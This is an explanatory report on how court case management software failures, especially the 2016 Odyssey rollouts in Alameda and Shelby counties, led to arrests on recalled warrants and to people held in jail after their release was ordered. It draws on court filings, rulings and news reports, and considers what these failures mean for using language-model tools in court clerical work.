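# Court software failures and their lessons for using AI in court administration

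## How a court record leads to an arrest or a release

A case management system is the software in which a court records its cases, filings, hearings, orders and warrants. Its core is the docket, the official chronological list of filings and events in a case. Court clerks keep the docket, but many people outside the clerk's office act on it. Police officers arrest people because a database that receives court data lists a warrant. Jail staff release or hold people depending on which orders have reached the jail. An error in the record can therefore put someone in jail overnight without a judge's order.

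American courts have been moving this work onto shared statewide systems. *Connecting Tennessee's Courts* (2026), a 50-state review by the think tank ThinkTennessee, found that 25 states had a unified system by August 2026 and another 15 were working on one. Tennessee, one of the 15, still had more than 400 courts on 14 separate systems.

### From the judge's words to a traffic stop

Suppose a driver misses a hearing over an unpaid ticket. The judge signs a bench warrant, an order to arrest someone, often for missing a hearing. Ten days later the driver comes to court and explains, and the judge recalls the warrant aloud. This cancels the warrant, so it should no longer lead to arrest. But no computer record changes until a clerk enters the recall.

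Clerks do not always enter a judge's decision into the court's software right away. NCCALJ's *Interim Report* (2016), from a commission that North Carolina's chief justice convened to review the courts, describes officials writing decisions on paper files during court for someone to copy into software later. Some people told the commission of cases whose outcome was written only on the outside of a folder, which was put in a box without the outcome ever being entered into any system. Late entry is the earliest point at which the process leading from a court record to an arrest or release can fail, and it can happen even when nothing malfunctions.

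In December 2013, immigration officers at Phoenix's airport held a traveller while they checked a warrant from nearby Scottsdale, although the traveller had paid the warrant fees at the Scottsdale court three hours earlier. The case appears in a Scottsdale police supervisor's slides in *Warrant Management*, a webinar from the National Center for State Courts (NCSC), which advises state courts.

Clerks mostly enter events as codes from a list, and the software acts on the code. If a judge recalls a warrant but the clerk picks the code for a rescheduled hearing, the docket looks up to date while the warrant stays active. This error, the *wrong code*, can also arise between agencies, because courts and police often keep different code tables. In the same webinar, Stacey Kirk of Colorado's state courts warned that without a synchronised table of laws, it can be hard to match a court's warrant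 to the national code that police use.

When the clerk saves the entry, the system updates the docket. The change then has to reach the police through an interface, a link that passes data from one system to another. In Colorado, for example, police can see a warrant about 20 seconds after a clerk enters it in the court's system.

In the general model in NCSC's *Warrant Recall*, the clerk sends the recall to the police agency that holds the warrant, such as the sheriff. That agency sends it to the warrant database, where the entry changes to "recalled". If the warrant is also in the FBI's national file, the National Crime Information Center (NCIC), the database then forwards the recall there. In other versions, the clerk sends the recall to the database first, or to the database and the sheriff at the same time.

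States differ in how much of this process depends on people. When a Colorado court cancels a warrant, software deletes it from the state and national files without any action by the police. *Warrants* (2024), a set of training slides from the Utah Criminal Justice Information System (UCJIS), describes a more manual process for felony warrants. A state office runs a report of recalled warrants and emails the police agency concerned, whose staff must then remove the national entry.

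An interface can fail with or without raising an alert. If a new Utah warrant lacks a required field, the transfer leaves the warrant out and the court receives an email listing it. A transfer that drops a recall without an error report is much worse, because the court's screen then shows the warrant as cancelled while the police screen shows it as active, and neither looks wrong to the person reading it. A wrong or missing record that raises no alert is called a silent error.

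Where people pass on court decisions by phone or email, the failure is a *lost message*. In January 1991 a Phoenix officer stopped a driver named Evans for going the wrong way down a one-way street, and the computer in the patrol car showed a warrant that a judge had cancelled 17 days earlier. According to the U.S. Supreme Court's decision in *Arizona v. Evans* (1995), a court clerk would normally phone the sheriff's office, which would delete the warrant, and the clerk would write down who had called and who had answered. Evans's file held no such note, and the sheriff's office had no record of a call. The trial court never decided which office was at fault, though Justice O'Connor thought the evidence pointed strongly to a court employee.

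The last break point is the *stale copy*, a record that was correct when made but has not been updated since. A stale copy led to the arrest in *Herring v. United States*, which the U.S. Supreme Court decided in 2009. In July 2004 an investigator in Coffee County, Alabama, asked a warrant clerk to check on Bennie Dean Herring, and she phoned her counterpart in neighbouring Dale County. The Dale County sheriff's database listed an active warrant, which the court had recalled five months before. Justice Ginsburg noted in dissent that the sheriff's database had no electronic link to the court clerk's, although the clerk's office was in the basement of the same building. Officers arrested and searched Herring. The error came to light within 10 to 15 minutes, only because the Coffee County clerk had asked for a faxed copy of the warrant and her counterpart could not find one.

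In both cases the Court declined to bar the evidence police had found. The majority in *Herring* saw no sign that errors in Dale County were routine, partly because two warrant clerks could remember no similar mix-up. Their memory is weak support because, as Ginsburg pointed out, the record showed no routine practice of checking the database, so the clerks could remember only errors that had surfaced. O'Connor had already written in *Evans* that police could not reasonably rely on a system that had no mechanism for ensuring its accuracy and regularly led to false arrests.

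Stale copies last because entries in the national file generally don't expire. Under the current rules in UCJIS's *Wanted Person File* (2026), an agency needs a warrant on file to support an ordinary entry, and if nobody locates the person, the entry stays until someone clears or cancels it. Only temporary entries, which police can make before they have a warrant, expire automatically, after 48 hours.

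Two checks can catch a stale warrant entry before it leads to an arrest. The first is periodic validation, in which the agency that owns the entry must confirm that it is complete, accurate and still active. Wisconsin DOJ's *2026 Validation Handout* (2026) lists the court among the sources to ask. According to Utah's slides, the first validation comes 60 to 90 days after entry and later ones about a year apart. If a judge recalls a warrant in its fourth month and the message is lost, the next scheduled check may be ten months away. The second check is hit confirmation, in which the officer who finds the person asks the owning agency whether the warrant is still active. The agency has ten minutes to answer an urgent request and an hour to answer a routine one.

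NCSC's *Operational Requirements* argues that police no longer need to confirm warrants once they exchange them with courts automatically and reliably, because every warrant listed in the police database is then valid. This argument depends on the exchange being reliable. If it fails without an obvious error, a confirmation request is the step most likely to reveal the problem, so an agency that has abolished these requests is less likely to notice it.

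Reconciliation can replace them. It means comparing two systems' records of the same facts and investigating every difference. For example, Colorado's courts run a program once a month that checks their warrants against the national file.

### From a release order to the jail door

A release order also begins with a judge announcing a decision and a clerk typing it. Before jail staff let the prisoner go, they must be sure that nothing else requires them to hold that person. Keeping someone after the legal authority to do so has ended is called overdetention.

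The San Diego Sheriff's *Court Update* (2022), a manual for jail processing staff, shows how much of this work can be done by hand. The court issues a separate document for each case. A technician must look up the prisoner by name, date of birth or booking number, because starting from the case number could lead to the wrong person. The technician then finds the right arrest, checks whether other cases or out-of-county warrants remain open, and enters the release. A second employee compares the court document with the jail's record before the release goes ahead. Some orders reach the prisoner's jail by fax, and staff recheck a tray of faxed releases before the shift ends.

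Other sheriffs have created their own safeguards. The Los Angeles County Sheriff's Department's *In-Court Release Process for County Jail Inmates* requires deputies to make sure that they have every page of a release order. Under another of the department's documents, *Releases*, bailiffs look up each prisoner's other cases at the start of the shift and encourage the court to hear likely releases first. In Maricopa County, Arizona, sheriff's office staff compare the electronic record with the paper custody file by hand and take any unresolved discrepancy to a supervisor.

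A release order can fail at the same points as a warrant. A clerk with a backlog may not enter Monday's order until Thursday. A technician may attach it to the wrong arrest, or the clerk may enter a code that marks the case as continued. The transfer to the jail's system may fail, or the second page of a fax may not print. Even when the order arrives intact, staff may keep holding the person because the jail's records still list an older case that a court dismissed the year before.

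A recalled warrant that still appears active harms someone only if an officer runs the name, but a missing release order does harm from the first hour because the jail keeps holding the prisoner until it receives the order. Normal processing time also hides delays. Allegheny County's *Release Process* gives the Pennsylvania county's jail up to 48 hours to release someone, counted from midnight on the day the court sends the order, although people who post bond usually leave within three hours of the paperwork's arrival. Staff and families may therefore take a day or two to suspect that an order is missing.

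### Why courts replaced old systems

Many of the failures in the later sections began when a court switched software, and the courts had good reasons to switch. The circuit court of Montgomery County, Maryland, had entered data in its own custom-built system since January 1977. North Carolina's courts handled about 2.7 million cases a year with more than 200 applications, most of them built in-house. NCCALJ found that the applications were getting harder to maintain as their technology became obsolete and the developers who understood it reached retirement. Staff typed the same facts into several databases because no single database held a whole case. The commission expected one integrated system to save time and reduce data entry errors like those described above.

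Replacing a system also creates a risk of errors in data conversion, when records move from the old system to the new one. Each old code has to be mapped to a new one, because old fields "almost never match" new ones (Court Tech Bulletin, 2012). If the old code for "warrant recalled" is mistakenly mapped to the new code for "warrant issued", every recalled warrant becomes active on the day of the switch.

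The fullest inside account is *Developing Court Capabilities and Insights through Data Conversion* (2022), by Fox and Yamagata, two researchers on the Montgomery County court's staff. Where the new statewide system had a matching field, the data moved across. Otherwise, the team tried to put whatever users thought important into a notes field, where people can still read it but a program that looks for a coded value will not find it. Over nine cycles, as many as 59 reviewers compared old and new versions of sample cases, spending four to six hours on each case. By September 2020 they had logged 406 problems and rated 40 of them "showstopper". When the system went live in October 2021, the total was 449, with two still open.

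That conversion was careful, and the people who ran it had an interest in describing it well, but the team still discussed what partner agencies needed from the court's data too close to the launch. Fox and Yamagata wished that they had begun regular meetings earlier. A new court system needs new interfaces with the police and the jail. In NCAOC's *eCourts Initiatives* (2021), North Carolina planned to connect its replacement warrant system to the motor vehicle agency, corrections and law enforcement, among others.

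Parallel running, which means operating the old and new systems together for a time and comparing their results, can catch errors that reviewers miss. For example, clerks could enter every warrant in both systems for a month and compare the two lists of active warrants each evening. This means double work for clerks who may already be behind. North Carolina planned twelve phases across the state, with a "big bang" rollout in each that moved all case types at once. Phasing of this kind protects the counties that switch later but does little for people whose cases are in the first ones.

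### Language-model tools and the choice of cases

A large language model (LLM) is an AI system, trained on text, that reads and writes documents. An LLM clerk tool is software that uses an LLM for clerks' work, such as sorting filings, drafting docket entries or summarising records. It is used at the start of the process that leads to an arrest or release, where a person would otherwise turn a judge's words or a lawyer's filing into an entry that police and jails act on.

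None of the failures in the next six sections involved such a tool. They happened in the United States and Britain, and this report includes them because the harm came through the records software of a court or prison and was documented in a court motion, a lawsuit, an audit, an official review or a press investigation. They are a poor guide to how often such failures happen, because errors that nobody noticed, or that a clerk fixed, left no such documents.

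Several court software failures are known mainly from lawsuits and news reports, and the parties disagree about the cause. In Alameda County, California, the public defender blamed new software for false arrests, while the court's executive officer told KQED (*Alameda County Public Defender*) that the trouble lay partly in links to other agencies' systems and partly in clerks who could not keep up. Later reports can also present allegations as fact. ThinkTennessee says that technical issues in North Carolina's new system led jails to detain several people who had posted bond or met their release conditions, but its endnote cites a news article about a lawsuit in which the plaintiffs alleged this.

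## Alameda County, 2016: arrests on warrants that judges had recalled

On 1 August 2016 the Superior Court of Alameda County, which serves about 1.5 million people in and around Oakland, California, moved its criminal cases from CORPUS, a system about 40 years old, to Odyssey. Odyssey is made by Tyler Technologies, which supplies courts across the United States. Within a month Brendon Woods, the county's public defender, was receiving complaints. Some were about clients whom police had arrested on warrants that a judge had already recalled.

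The fullest account is *Petition for Original Writ of Mandate* (Woods and Denton, 2017), which Woods and an assistant filed with California's Court of Appeal. It argues one side's case and is angry in places, but it rests on sworn declarations, including one by Tracy Wellenkamp, who directed the Alameda County court's criminal operations. At a hearing on 31 January 2017, the parties agreed that the declarations were true. They went on to argue about blame and what the law required, and hardly at all about whether the arrests had happened.

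### A recall that needed two screens

Wellenkamp said recalled warrants stayed active because Odyssey did not cancel a warrant until the clerk had completed two tabs. The event code went on one, and the recall date and warrant amount went on the other. In CORPUS, clerks were supposed to fill in several fields, but the right event code alone cancelled the warrant. Clerks who forgot Odyssey's second tab, or who worked from CORPUS habit, left the warrant active while believing they had cancelled it. Wellenkamp said this had happened in a "significant number of cases".

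In one case, a judge recalled a defendant's bench warrant, released him without bail and ordered him to get "booked", meaning fingerprinted and photographed by the police. None of these orders were entered in Odyssey, because of what Woods and Denton call an inputting error. Police in Alameda County relied on CRIMS, a shared database that took its data from the court, rather than on Odyssey. The court had sent CRIMS nothing to show that the warrant had been recalled. When the defendant drove to the Berkeley police station to be booked, as ordered, officers took him into custody on the recalled warrant. He spent two days in jail, and his car was towed.

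In most of these cases the person stayed in custody while a lawyer got the case back onto the court's calendar and had the record corrected. In September 2016 four officers came to the home of a 24-year-old in Fremont over a missed hearing that a judge had already dealt with. *Court Won't Act on Computer Glitch That Generates Bad Orders and Warrants* reports that he stayed in jail until his father posted $1,500 bail. He told the *San Francisco Chronicle* that the arrest had hurt his relationships with his parents and neighbours, who assumed that four police officers would not make such a mistake. KQED reported that a judge recalled another man's warrant on 17 January 2017, but police arrested him two days later and he spent almost a week in jail before anyone corrected the record.

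### Too slow for a busy courtroom

The court wanted clerks to enter orders while the judge was still speaking. Before the launch, Wellenkamp played a training video of a judge setting terms of probation and asked Tyler's own specialist to enter them live, but the specialist could not capture any of them.

A representative of the clerks' union said that a task that had taken two mouse clicks could take 25 in Odyssey, according to ABA Journal's *Courthouse software issues have led to wrongful arrests, public defender says*. Woods said that the time needed to update a record had gone from around a minute to as much as 30, according to a BBC story carried by MyBroadband, *When a system update gets you arrested*. Both had a side in the dispute, and neither figure comes from a timed test, but the court's executive officer, Chad Finke, also called the interface cumbersome.

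Slow data entry created a backlog in Alameda because most of its criminal work went through "calendar courts", which hold one short hearing after another. By early 2017 more than 12,000 files were waiting to go into Odyssey, and the backlog was growing by 200 to 300 files a day. Digitizing one paper file took nearly 50 steps, so the court shipped thousands to Los Angeles for scanning. Woods and Denton estimated that a clerk had only a slightly better than even chance of finding a future court date in the system.

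The backlog also kept more than 100 prisoners in the county jail after judges had sentenced them to state prison, because nobody had processed their papers. Many were losing the chance to earn credits in prison programmes. One man was sentenced on 6 July 2016, but the court did not file the document that would send him to prison until 15 December, and he was still in the jail on 10 January. The petition blames Odyssey for this, but he was sentenced almost four weeks before Odyssey went live, so the new software cannot explain the start of the delay.

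A backlog and a half-finished recall can both put someone in jail. A clerk working through the backlog will eventually reach a late order, but nobody will go back to a recall left unfinished after the first tab, because the clerk who entered it thinks it is done.

### Errors that no clerk typed

Some orders were entered correctly in Odyssey but never reached CRIMS. One judge removed a curfew from a defendant's probation, but CRIMS never received the change, and police detained the defendant several times for breaking the curfew. In another case, a judge ended a man's probation and the order to stay away from a Safeway supermarket that came with it, but CRIMS still showed both. Police arrested the man twice, once for using the shop's toilet and once for sheltering from the rain under its awning, and he spent 14 days in custody. Woods and Denton attribute the Safeway error to the interface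 in one sentence and to "inputting" a few lines later. The defenders could see the result but often not which step had gone wrong. The step matters because a programmer has to fix a faulty interface, while a clerk who enters orders wrongly needs training or a simpler screen.

The error with drug offenders was different. California law required some people convicted of drug offences to register with the police, under a separate statute from the one that created the sex offender register. Odyssey converted every drug registration into a sex offender registration. This looks like the bad code mapping described earlier, which could happen without any clerk making a mistake. The error lasted almost three months, until the end of October. One software fix appears to have stopped it, because it affected every drug registration in the same way.

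Misdemeanours that Odyssey listed as felonies were harder to correct. Wellenkamp attributed these to "conversion errors", the petition's term for mistakes made when staff converted paper files to digital ones. A defendant who had pleaded no contest to two misdemeanour driving offences in December 2013 was still listed as a felon. Felony probation typically lasts two years longer than misdemeanour probation, and California police can often search people on probation without a warrant, so officers who trusted the entry might search someone whose probation had ended. The defendant's file lacked the plea form, the transcript and the clerk's minutes, so nothing in it showed that the felony label was wrong.

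By January 2017 the court had found another fault. When a judge took over a case and the clerk entered the new judge's name, Odyssey also put that name on all the earlier hearings. Wellenkamp wrote that the software was "in effect rewriting the history of the case".

### What the counts measure

Woods's first motion, filed in mid-November 2016, listed 26 cases of harm since the launch, KQED reported at the time. Woods later told the court that the people in those cases had spent 130 days in custody because of the errors. By the hearing on 31 January 2017, the list had reached 51 cases. Of these, 21 were arrests on recalled warrants or on probation conditions that no longer applied, or three to four a month. (The petition gives the total as 52 and includes a few people who narrowly escaped harm.)

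The third figure, about 2,000, is the number of motions, not victims. From November, the public defender's office filed the same motion in every case it handled, whether or not anything had gone wrong in that case. The total was close to 2,200 when the court heard the motions together in January.

The list of 51 is almost certainly too short. It covers only clients of one office whose lawyers noticed the error or who complained, so it leaves out people with private lawyers. Jacobson, the judge who later ruled on the motions, did not dispute Woods' description of the list as a "snapshot".

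Nobody had counted wrongful arrests before Odyssey, so its record can't be compared directly with that of CORPUS. Woods said that in 20 years at the office he had never seen such mistakes from a data system. He and Denton also compare Alameda with the two Supreme Court cases from the previous section. In *Evans*, a witness estimated that such errors happened once every three or four years, but that estimate, like the clerks' recollection in *Herring*, relied on memory. Better evidence comes from the district attorney's office and Wellenkamp, who had no reason to help Woods. The office told the court that unrecalled warrants were a particular concern, and Wellenkamp described a way for a recall to fail in Odyssey that did not exist in CORPUS. An increase in wrongful arrests seems clear enough, though its size is unknown.

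### The public defender asks for a deadline

Woods asked that the court complete the record of each hearing and send it to CRIMS within 24 hours, or the same day if an order changed whether someone was in custody. If the court could not do this, he wanted it to go back to its old system.

Woods and Denton made three legal arguments. First, California's Government Code tells clerks to enter orders "forthwith", which they read as the same day or the next, relying on a 2007 California Supreme Court decision. Second, they argued that defendants have a constitutional right to a complete record, which they need to appeal properly. Third, they cited the Fourth Amendment, which forbids unreasonable searches and seizures. In *People v. Ramirez* (1983), the California Supreme Court had held that an arrest based only on a recalled warrant is unlawful. The court made law enforcement officials collectively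 responsible for keeping outdated warrants out of their channels, and said that computers increased this duty.

Morris Jacobson, the court's presiding judge, ruled on the demand against his own court. He refused it on 3 March 2017 in a 13-page order, covered in an Ars Technica story that Low (2017) reposted in *Judge Rules No Need To Fix Software That Incorrectly Resulted In Arrests*. Jacobson accepted that Odyssey had led to unlawful arrests and searches, but he read "forthwith" as "within a reasonable time" and found no rule that set a 24-hour limit. On the Fourth Amendment, he wrote that clerical errors "will occur regardless of the case management system used by the court".

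CORPUS also had errors, but the complaint was that Odyssey produced more of them, including a kind that CORPUS had not allowed. Jacobson himself had said something similar at the hearing, when he spoke of arrests on warrants that, under the old system, the court would have known were inactive.

His doubts about the remedy were better founded. A 24-hour deadline would have reduced the backlog if the court could have found the staff to meet it. It would not have stopped the errors of clerks who finished only the first tab, because they would have believed they had met the deadline. A daily comparison of the judges' recalls with the warrants still active in CRIMS would have caught those errors, and changing Odyssey to make the event code sufficient again would have prevented them. Woods and Denton told the Court of Appeal that the problem needed either a software redesign or more staff.

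That court rejected both petitions without deciding the merits. It turned away the first in January because Jacobson had not yet ruled. It rejected the second on 28 June 2017, according to another Ars Technica story, excerpted by Chiv (2017) in *California appeals court rejects public defender's request to fix "flawed" court software*. *Court Won't Act on Computer Glitch* gives the judges' reasons. They held that Woods had no standing because he was acting for himself and not for a particular defendant, although the petition also named a defendant, Eric Cruz. They said that he should have gone to the superior court first. They also said that the superior court had not been a party to the earlier proceedings, so it had not had a chance to present evidence or argue the law. Eleven months after the launch, no court had decided whether the county's courts were breaking the law by keeping such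 records.

### Tyler and the court blame each other

Finke traced the purchase to 2008. During the recession the state took some of the courts' reserves, and a planned statewide case management system never materialised, so California's 58 county courts had to modernise separately and with less money. Many chose Odyssey, but Finke said that few had tried it on criminal cases, and he doubted it was designed for as many as Alameda handled. The court dropped its plan to use Odyssey for family, probate and civil cases. Johnson (2016) reported in *Alameda County court cancels part of its contract with services provider* that the court had cancelled part of the contract by early December 2016.

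Tyler rejected this account. In January 2017 a spokesman said the company knew of no software issues in Alameda that would cause the reported problems. A company statement in February, quoted in KQED's *Alameda County Court Dispute With Software Vendor Escalates, Could Spark Litigation*, said Alameda was "representative of neither Odyssey implementations" nor Tyler's usual relations with clients. Tyler said that 24 California counties used Odyssey successfully, 15 of them for criminal cases, and that Alameda had gone live before it was ready, despite repeated advice to settle technical issues first. Finke replied that the court disagreed with Tyler's version of the facts but would not give details because the dispute could lead to lawsuits. The two sides were preparing for mediation. In the BBC story, Tyler also blamed poor training and links to other companies' software.

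Tyler has a point about the other counties. If the software alone were at fault, one would expect the same trouble wherever a court used it for criminal cases. Woods had warned before the launch that the system was not ready, and Finke said in February that the problem was less bugs than whether Odyssey was "the right fit". But the January denial is hard to reconcile with the sex offender registrations, which stopped only after a software fix. Some of the 25 other California counties with Odyssey contracts also reported similar problems, and court staff set up a "California Tyler User Group", according to an article by the law professor Elizabeth Joh on the site of Stanford's Center for Internet and Society. Woods said that San Bernardino, which Tyler held up as a success, had suffered severe problems too.

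In the meantime, staff used paper to make sure that release orders reached the sheriff's deputies. Finke set up what he called a triage model, in which staff handled anything about warrants or custody first while backlogs grew elsewhere. He said other counties had solved the problem by hiring, but Alameda could not afford to. In February, Tyler was still rolling out "Clerk Edition", an add-on that fills in some fields automatically.

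These arrests did become rarer, as even Woods said in March, though he put the rate above what it had been before Odyssey. Finke spoke too soon in November, when he told KQED that the erroneous warrants were "extremely, largely resolved" because a technical fault behind them appeared to be fixed. Two months later, police made the 19 January arrest described above. By March he was crediting the improvement to how the court deployed its staff, and said that the software had not changed significantly. Denton, the assistant public defender, had told the court in January that he doubted the clerks could sustain their pace.

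### The same arrest in Sonoma County

Sonoma County, north of San Francisco, started using Odyssey for criminal cases in August 2017, a year after Alameda. Within weeks, a 54-year-old man in Santa Rosa asked the police to help him collect his belongings from a bad living situation. Officers ran his name, found a warrant and jailed him. A judge had lifted it the day before, but the change had not yet appeared in the new system, according to the county's public defender, Kathleen Pozzi, in Petaluma360's *Sonoma County's new criminal court system an odyssey for attorneys*.

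Delay was clearly the problem here, whereas it is uncertain whether tabs and interfaces contributed to some of the Alameda arrests. Clerks could not keep pace in busy courtrooms, and lawyers said that late updates affected as many as 3,000 cases. Jail staff worked overtime to write down the court's minutes on paper and type them into their existing system, and jail officials said that they had not held anyone too long or released anyone too soon. Pozzi described a different harm, in which a 35-year-old with a drug addiction missed an open bed in a treatment programme because the transfer order came through late, and stayed in jail for days.

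Delay can also help a defendant. The district attorney, Jill Ravitch, said that a domestic violence case against someone who had failed to appear had dropped off the calendar without explanation. Gary Nadler, the acting presiding judge, did not regret the change and expected the problems to end soon.

### Why the law puts little pressure on record-keepers

When American police arrest or search someone unlawfully, the main penalty within the criminal case is the exclusionary rule, which stops prosecutors from using the evidence that police found. In theory, this could push courts to keep better records. When the Arizona Supreme Court excluded the marijuana that officers had found on Evans, it predicted that the rule would make record-keepers more efficient.

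The U.S. Supreme Court reversed that decision in 1995 by seven votes to two. The majority reasoned that the rule exists to deter police misconduct, and that throwing out evidence would do little to change how court clerks work, because they are not part of the police and have no stake in whether a prosecution succeeds. *Herring*, decided five to four in 2009, extended this reasoning to a mistake in a sheriff's own database. The majority let the evidence in because the error was "isolated negligence attenuated from the arrest". Both sides agreed that the arrest violated the Fourth Amendment, so the ruling allowed prosecutors to use evidence from an unconstitutional arrest caused by a bookkeeping error.

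This leniency is limited by Justice O'Connor's warning in *Evans* about unchecked record systems, which the majority in *Herring* cited. She added that police who benefit from computer records may not rely on them "blindly". Alameda's system after August 2016 came close to the one she described. The court's judge had accepted a list of unlawful arrests that grew every month, and police could hardly have missed the news coverage.

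Even so, her exception would have helped few of the people on Woods' list. It matters only when police arrest someone on a recalled warrant and find something incriminating, and prosecutors then bring charges over it. The exclusionary rule gives no remedy to the man who drove to the Berkeley police station to be booked and then spent two days in jail.

A defendant with evidence to suppress must still show that the errors are routine. An office that doesn't log its mistakes will tend to appear to make few, as Dale County's did in *Herring*. The pattern in Alameda could be proved only because public defenders collected cases one by one and Wellenkamp was candid about the cause. Writing about Alameda in *Slate*, Joh asked how an individual defendant could identify and challenge such errors, and concluded that "we don't have a very good answer".

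That leaves suits for damages, which can reach counties and perhaps vendors. The North Carolina lawsuit raises that question. Rory Little, a law professor at UC Hastings in San Francisco, told KQED in November 2016 that a court in Alameda's position should be very worried about being sued for damages, since it knew its system was keeping people in jail. Woods had asked only for accurate records, not damages, and Little thought the county should appreciate that.

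## Shelby County, 2016: people held in jail after their release was ordered

The criminal courts of Shelby County, Tennessee, which includes Memphis, began using Odyssey on 7 November 2016. Ten days later Issacca Powell, who had just spent two weeks in the county jail, sued the sheriff for damages. Others sued too, and the combined case ended in a $4.9 million settlement in 2021. Most of the plaintiffs said they could not get out of jail even though a judge had dismissed their charges or they could afford their bond, the money a defendant puts up to stay free until the case ends.

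Turnage, Brown, Tate and colleagues' *Class Action Complaint for Violations of the Civil Rights Act of 1871* (2019), the seventh amended version, gives the plaintiffs' account. Their lawyers had only limited access to the defendants' evidence when they wrote it, and the defendants denied wrongdoing, so its explanations of what went wrong need caution. Its dates are more reliable because the county could check them against its own records, although the judge noticed a wrong year in an earlier version.

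### Every system at once

For almost 20 years the county had tracked criminal cases with JSS, software it had written itself. JSS handled more than 28,000 cases a year, and a custom interface tied it closely to separate systems for the jail and the correction centre. The county wanted to give more agencies access to criminal records and set out to replace all three systems.

The county signed a contract with Tyler in July 2013. *Powell v. Oldham* (2018), from the U.S. District Court for the Western District of Tennessee, quotes the plan. Odyssey would serve the courts, and Global Tel*Link would supply an Offender Management System for the jail and the correction centre. Software from Software AG would form an "Info Hub" to carry data between the two systems.

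Each system needed data from the others, and under the contract none could go live until the exchanges between them were in place. This made it hard to replace the courts' software first and the jail's a year later. The county could still have tried running the old and new systems in parallel. Instead, the jail stopped using the old system on 1 November, and staff recorded arrests by hand until the new systems started on the 7th.

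When a judge dismissed a case under the new arrangement, a clerk had to enter the dismissal in Odyssey. A Tyler component called the Odyssey Translation Bus was supposed to turn the entry into a standard message for the hub. The hub would pass the message to the jail's system, which had to attach it to the right prisoner before a jailer could act on it. Information about who was in custody went from the jail to the court.

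Some people stayed in jail after judges dismissed their cases, and others had trouble getting a hearing or posting bond. A judge dismissed Jeremy Melton's drug charge on 14 November, but the jail held him until the 18th because, staff said, the order was not in the computer. Cortez Brown waited seven days to be released after a judge dismissed his case. Jailers gave Kimberly Allen a hearing date, but she was not on the court's schedule that day. Her husband tried for eight days to pay her $500 bond, but the jail's system did not list her. Powell reached a courtroom, but officials sent him back to jail because Odyssey showed no case against him.

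In all these cases, jailers kept holding people because a record was missing. Some caution makes sense, since a jail that released people on their word alone would free the wrong ones. But jailers held Allen even though they could find no paper or digital copy of her warrant.

### Terrence Drain's 24 days

Police arrested Terrence Drain without a warrant on 3 November, the third day of handwritten records. After such an arrest, a judge or similar official normally has 48 hours to decide whether the police had sufficient grounds, known as probable cause. The computer did not show Drain as booked into the jail until 8 November, and the plaintiffs say he got his review only after that. He spent four days in the booking area with almost no sleep because the crowded jail had no bed for him. He could not make calls or receive visitors because his jail identification number did not work.

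According to Odyssey, an official had set Drain's bond on 3 November, but neither Drain nor the people trying to find him learned of it until after 8 November. His friends and family then tried to pay but could not, because the bond did not appear in the clerk's software until 27 November. They paid that day, and the jail took at least six more hours to release him. The court dismissed the charges at his first hearing. A heading in the complaint implies that he spent 31 days in jail, but the complaint's dates add up to 24.

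Police arrested Travis Boyd at the same time and on the same charges as Drain. The computer listed Boyd as booked on 9 November. An official then set his bond, someone paid it promptly, and he was out two days later. Drain's bond was set during the week of paper records, and Boyd's after the switch. The most likely explanation for Drain's extra weeks in jail is that the 3 November decision stayed on paper until somebody typed it in. But two cases are weak evidence, and a bond set on 3 November does not fit well with a first review after the 8th. A fault in Odyssey or the hub could also have delayed the bond.

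The week of paper records cannot explain Melton's case, because his arrest and the dismissal came after the new systems had started. Not every bad record began with Odyssey. In February 2017 deputies jailed Scott Turnage for 80 hours on a 2014 court order over a $301.25 debt to a medical clinic. The order had expired in September 2015, more than a year before the switch, so either JSS had also kept it active or the data conversion had reactivated it. Another plaintiff, Keith Burgess, spent five days in jail on a recalled warrant, and the recall took four more months to reach Odyssey.

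### The warnings

The plaintiffs say that the county knew Odyssey was a bad choice. Lee Coffee, a criminal court judge, told the committee overseeing the replacement that Odyssey would not work well and that the committee should look for other software. Other counties had already had trouble. Ector County, Texas, lost data in 2011 and withheld payment from Tyler. That same year, communication between the criminal court and the jail broke down in Merced County, California. In 2014, Cameron County, Texas, had trouble keeping track of its prisoners. The plaintiffs also say that the defendants had postponed Shelby County's launch a few months earlier because they knew the system was not ready.

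The plaintiffs' most serious allegation is that the county cancelled the testing phase to save money. They make this claim "on information and belief", meaning that they believe it but cannot yet prove it. The contract called for a test of the whole process before staff training began, and recommended treating system testing as a "mock go live". Coffee's warning was about Odyssey as a product, but such a test could have revealed the problem that kept Melton in jail, because testers would have entered a dismissal in a courtroom and checked whether it appeared on a jailer's screen.

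There were also warnings after the switch had begun. On 4 November Earle Farrell, a spokesman for the sheriff, acknowledged that booking people into the jail was taking six times as long as usual. His advice to anyone facing a delay in getting out was "don't be arrested". Farrell was speaking three days before Odyssey went live, so the first delays came from the handwritten records, although the plaintiffs use his remarks against Odyssey. According to the plaintiffs, at least one defendant later said the county should have gone back to JSS but had not done so for budget reasons.

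### Six companies and no agreed cause

On 15 November, William Anderson, a judge in the county's General Sessions Criminal Court, apologised for the system and said that nobody could tell him what the problem was. He said that whenever he asked how something had happened, people answered, "it's not our fault, it was their fault".

On 7 December, Tyler Technologies (2016) responded that nothing reported to it indicated that Odyssey had kept anyone in jail too long. It said that Odyssey was one of six systems that had gone live in early November, and that separate vendors were responsible for the jail's system and for the links between systems. It put the value of its own contract at about $3.5 million, not the $9.7 million reported in the press, and called reports of difficulties in other places "at best misleading".

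Tyler's denial is narrower than it seems, because the company could speak only about what others had reported to it, and a jailer who cannot find a release order cannot tell which company's product lost it. Its remark about other places was also weak. Three weeks earlier, Alameda's public defender had told a court about 26 cases of harm. An official of California's Judicial Council, which sets policy for the state's courts, had said in November that courts there had reported 52 major issues with Odyssey, according to Courthouse News.

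By March 2017 Tyler was a defendant in Shelby County. It asked the court to dismiss the claims, arguing that its software ran only in the criminal courts and that other companies had handled the jail's system and the hub. In October 2018 Judge Samuel Mays found that the contract did not settle the matter. Under the contract, Tyler was responsible for the Translation Bus, but a contractor the county had not yet chosen was to map Odyssey's data to the hub. The contract did not show who had ended up doing the mapping.

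Mays dismissed the claim that Tyler had trained staff badly, because the plaintiffs identified no particular employee. He let the negligence claim go ahead, writing that Tyler could have foreseen that careless work on such software would keep people in jail too long. He relied on a 2008 decision about a contractor that had built a prisoner-tracking system for Dallas County, Texas. At that stage Mays had to accept the plaintiffs' allegations as true, so he did not decide whether Tyler was at fault. The ruling still matters to software vendors because it allowed prisoners who had no contract with Tyler to sue it for lost liberty.

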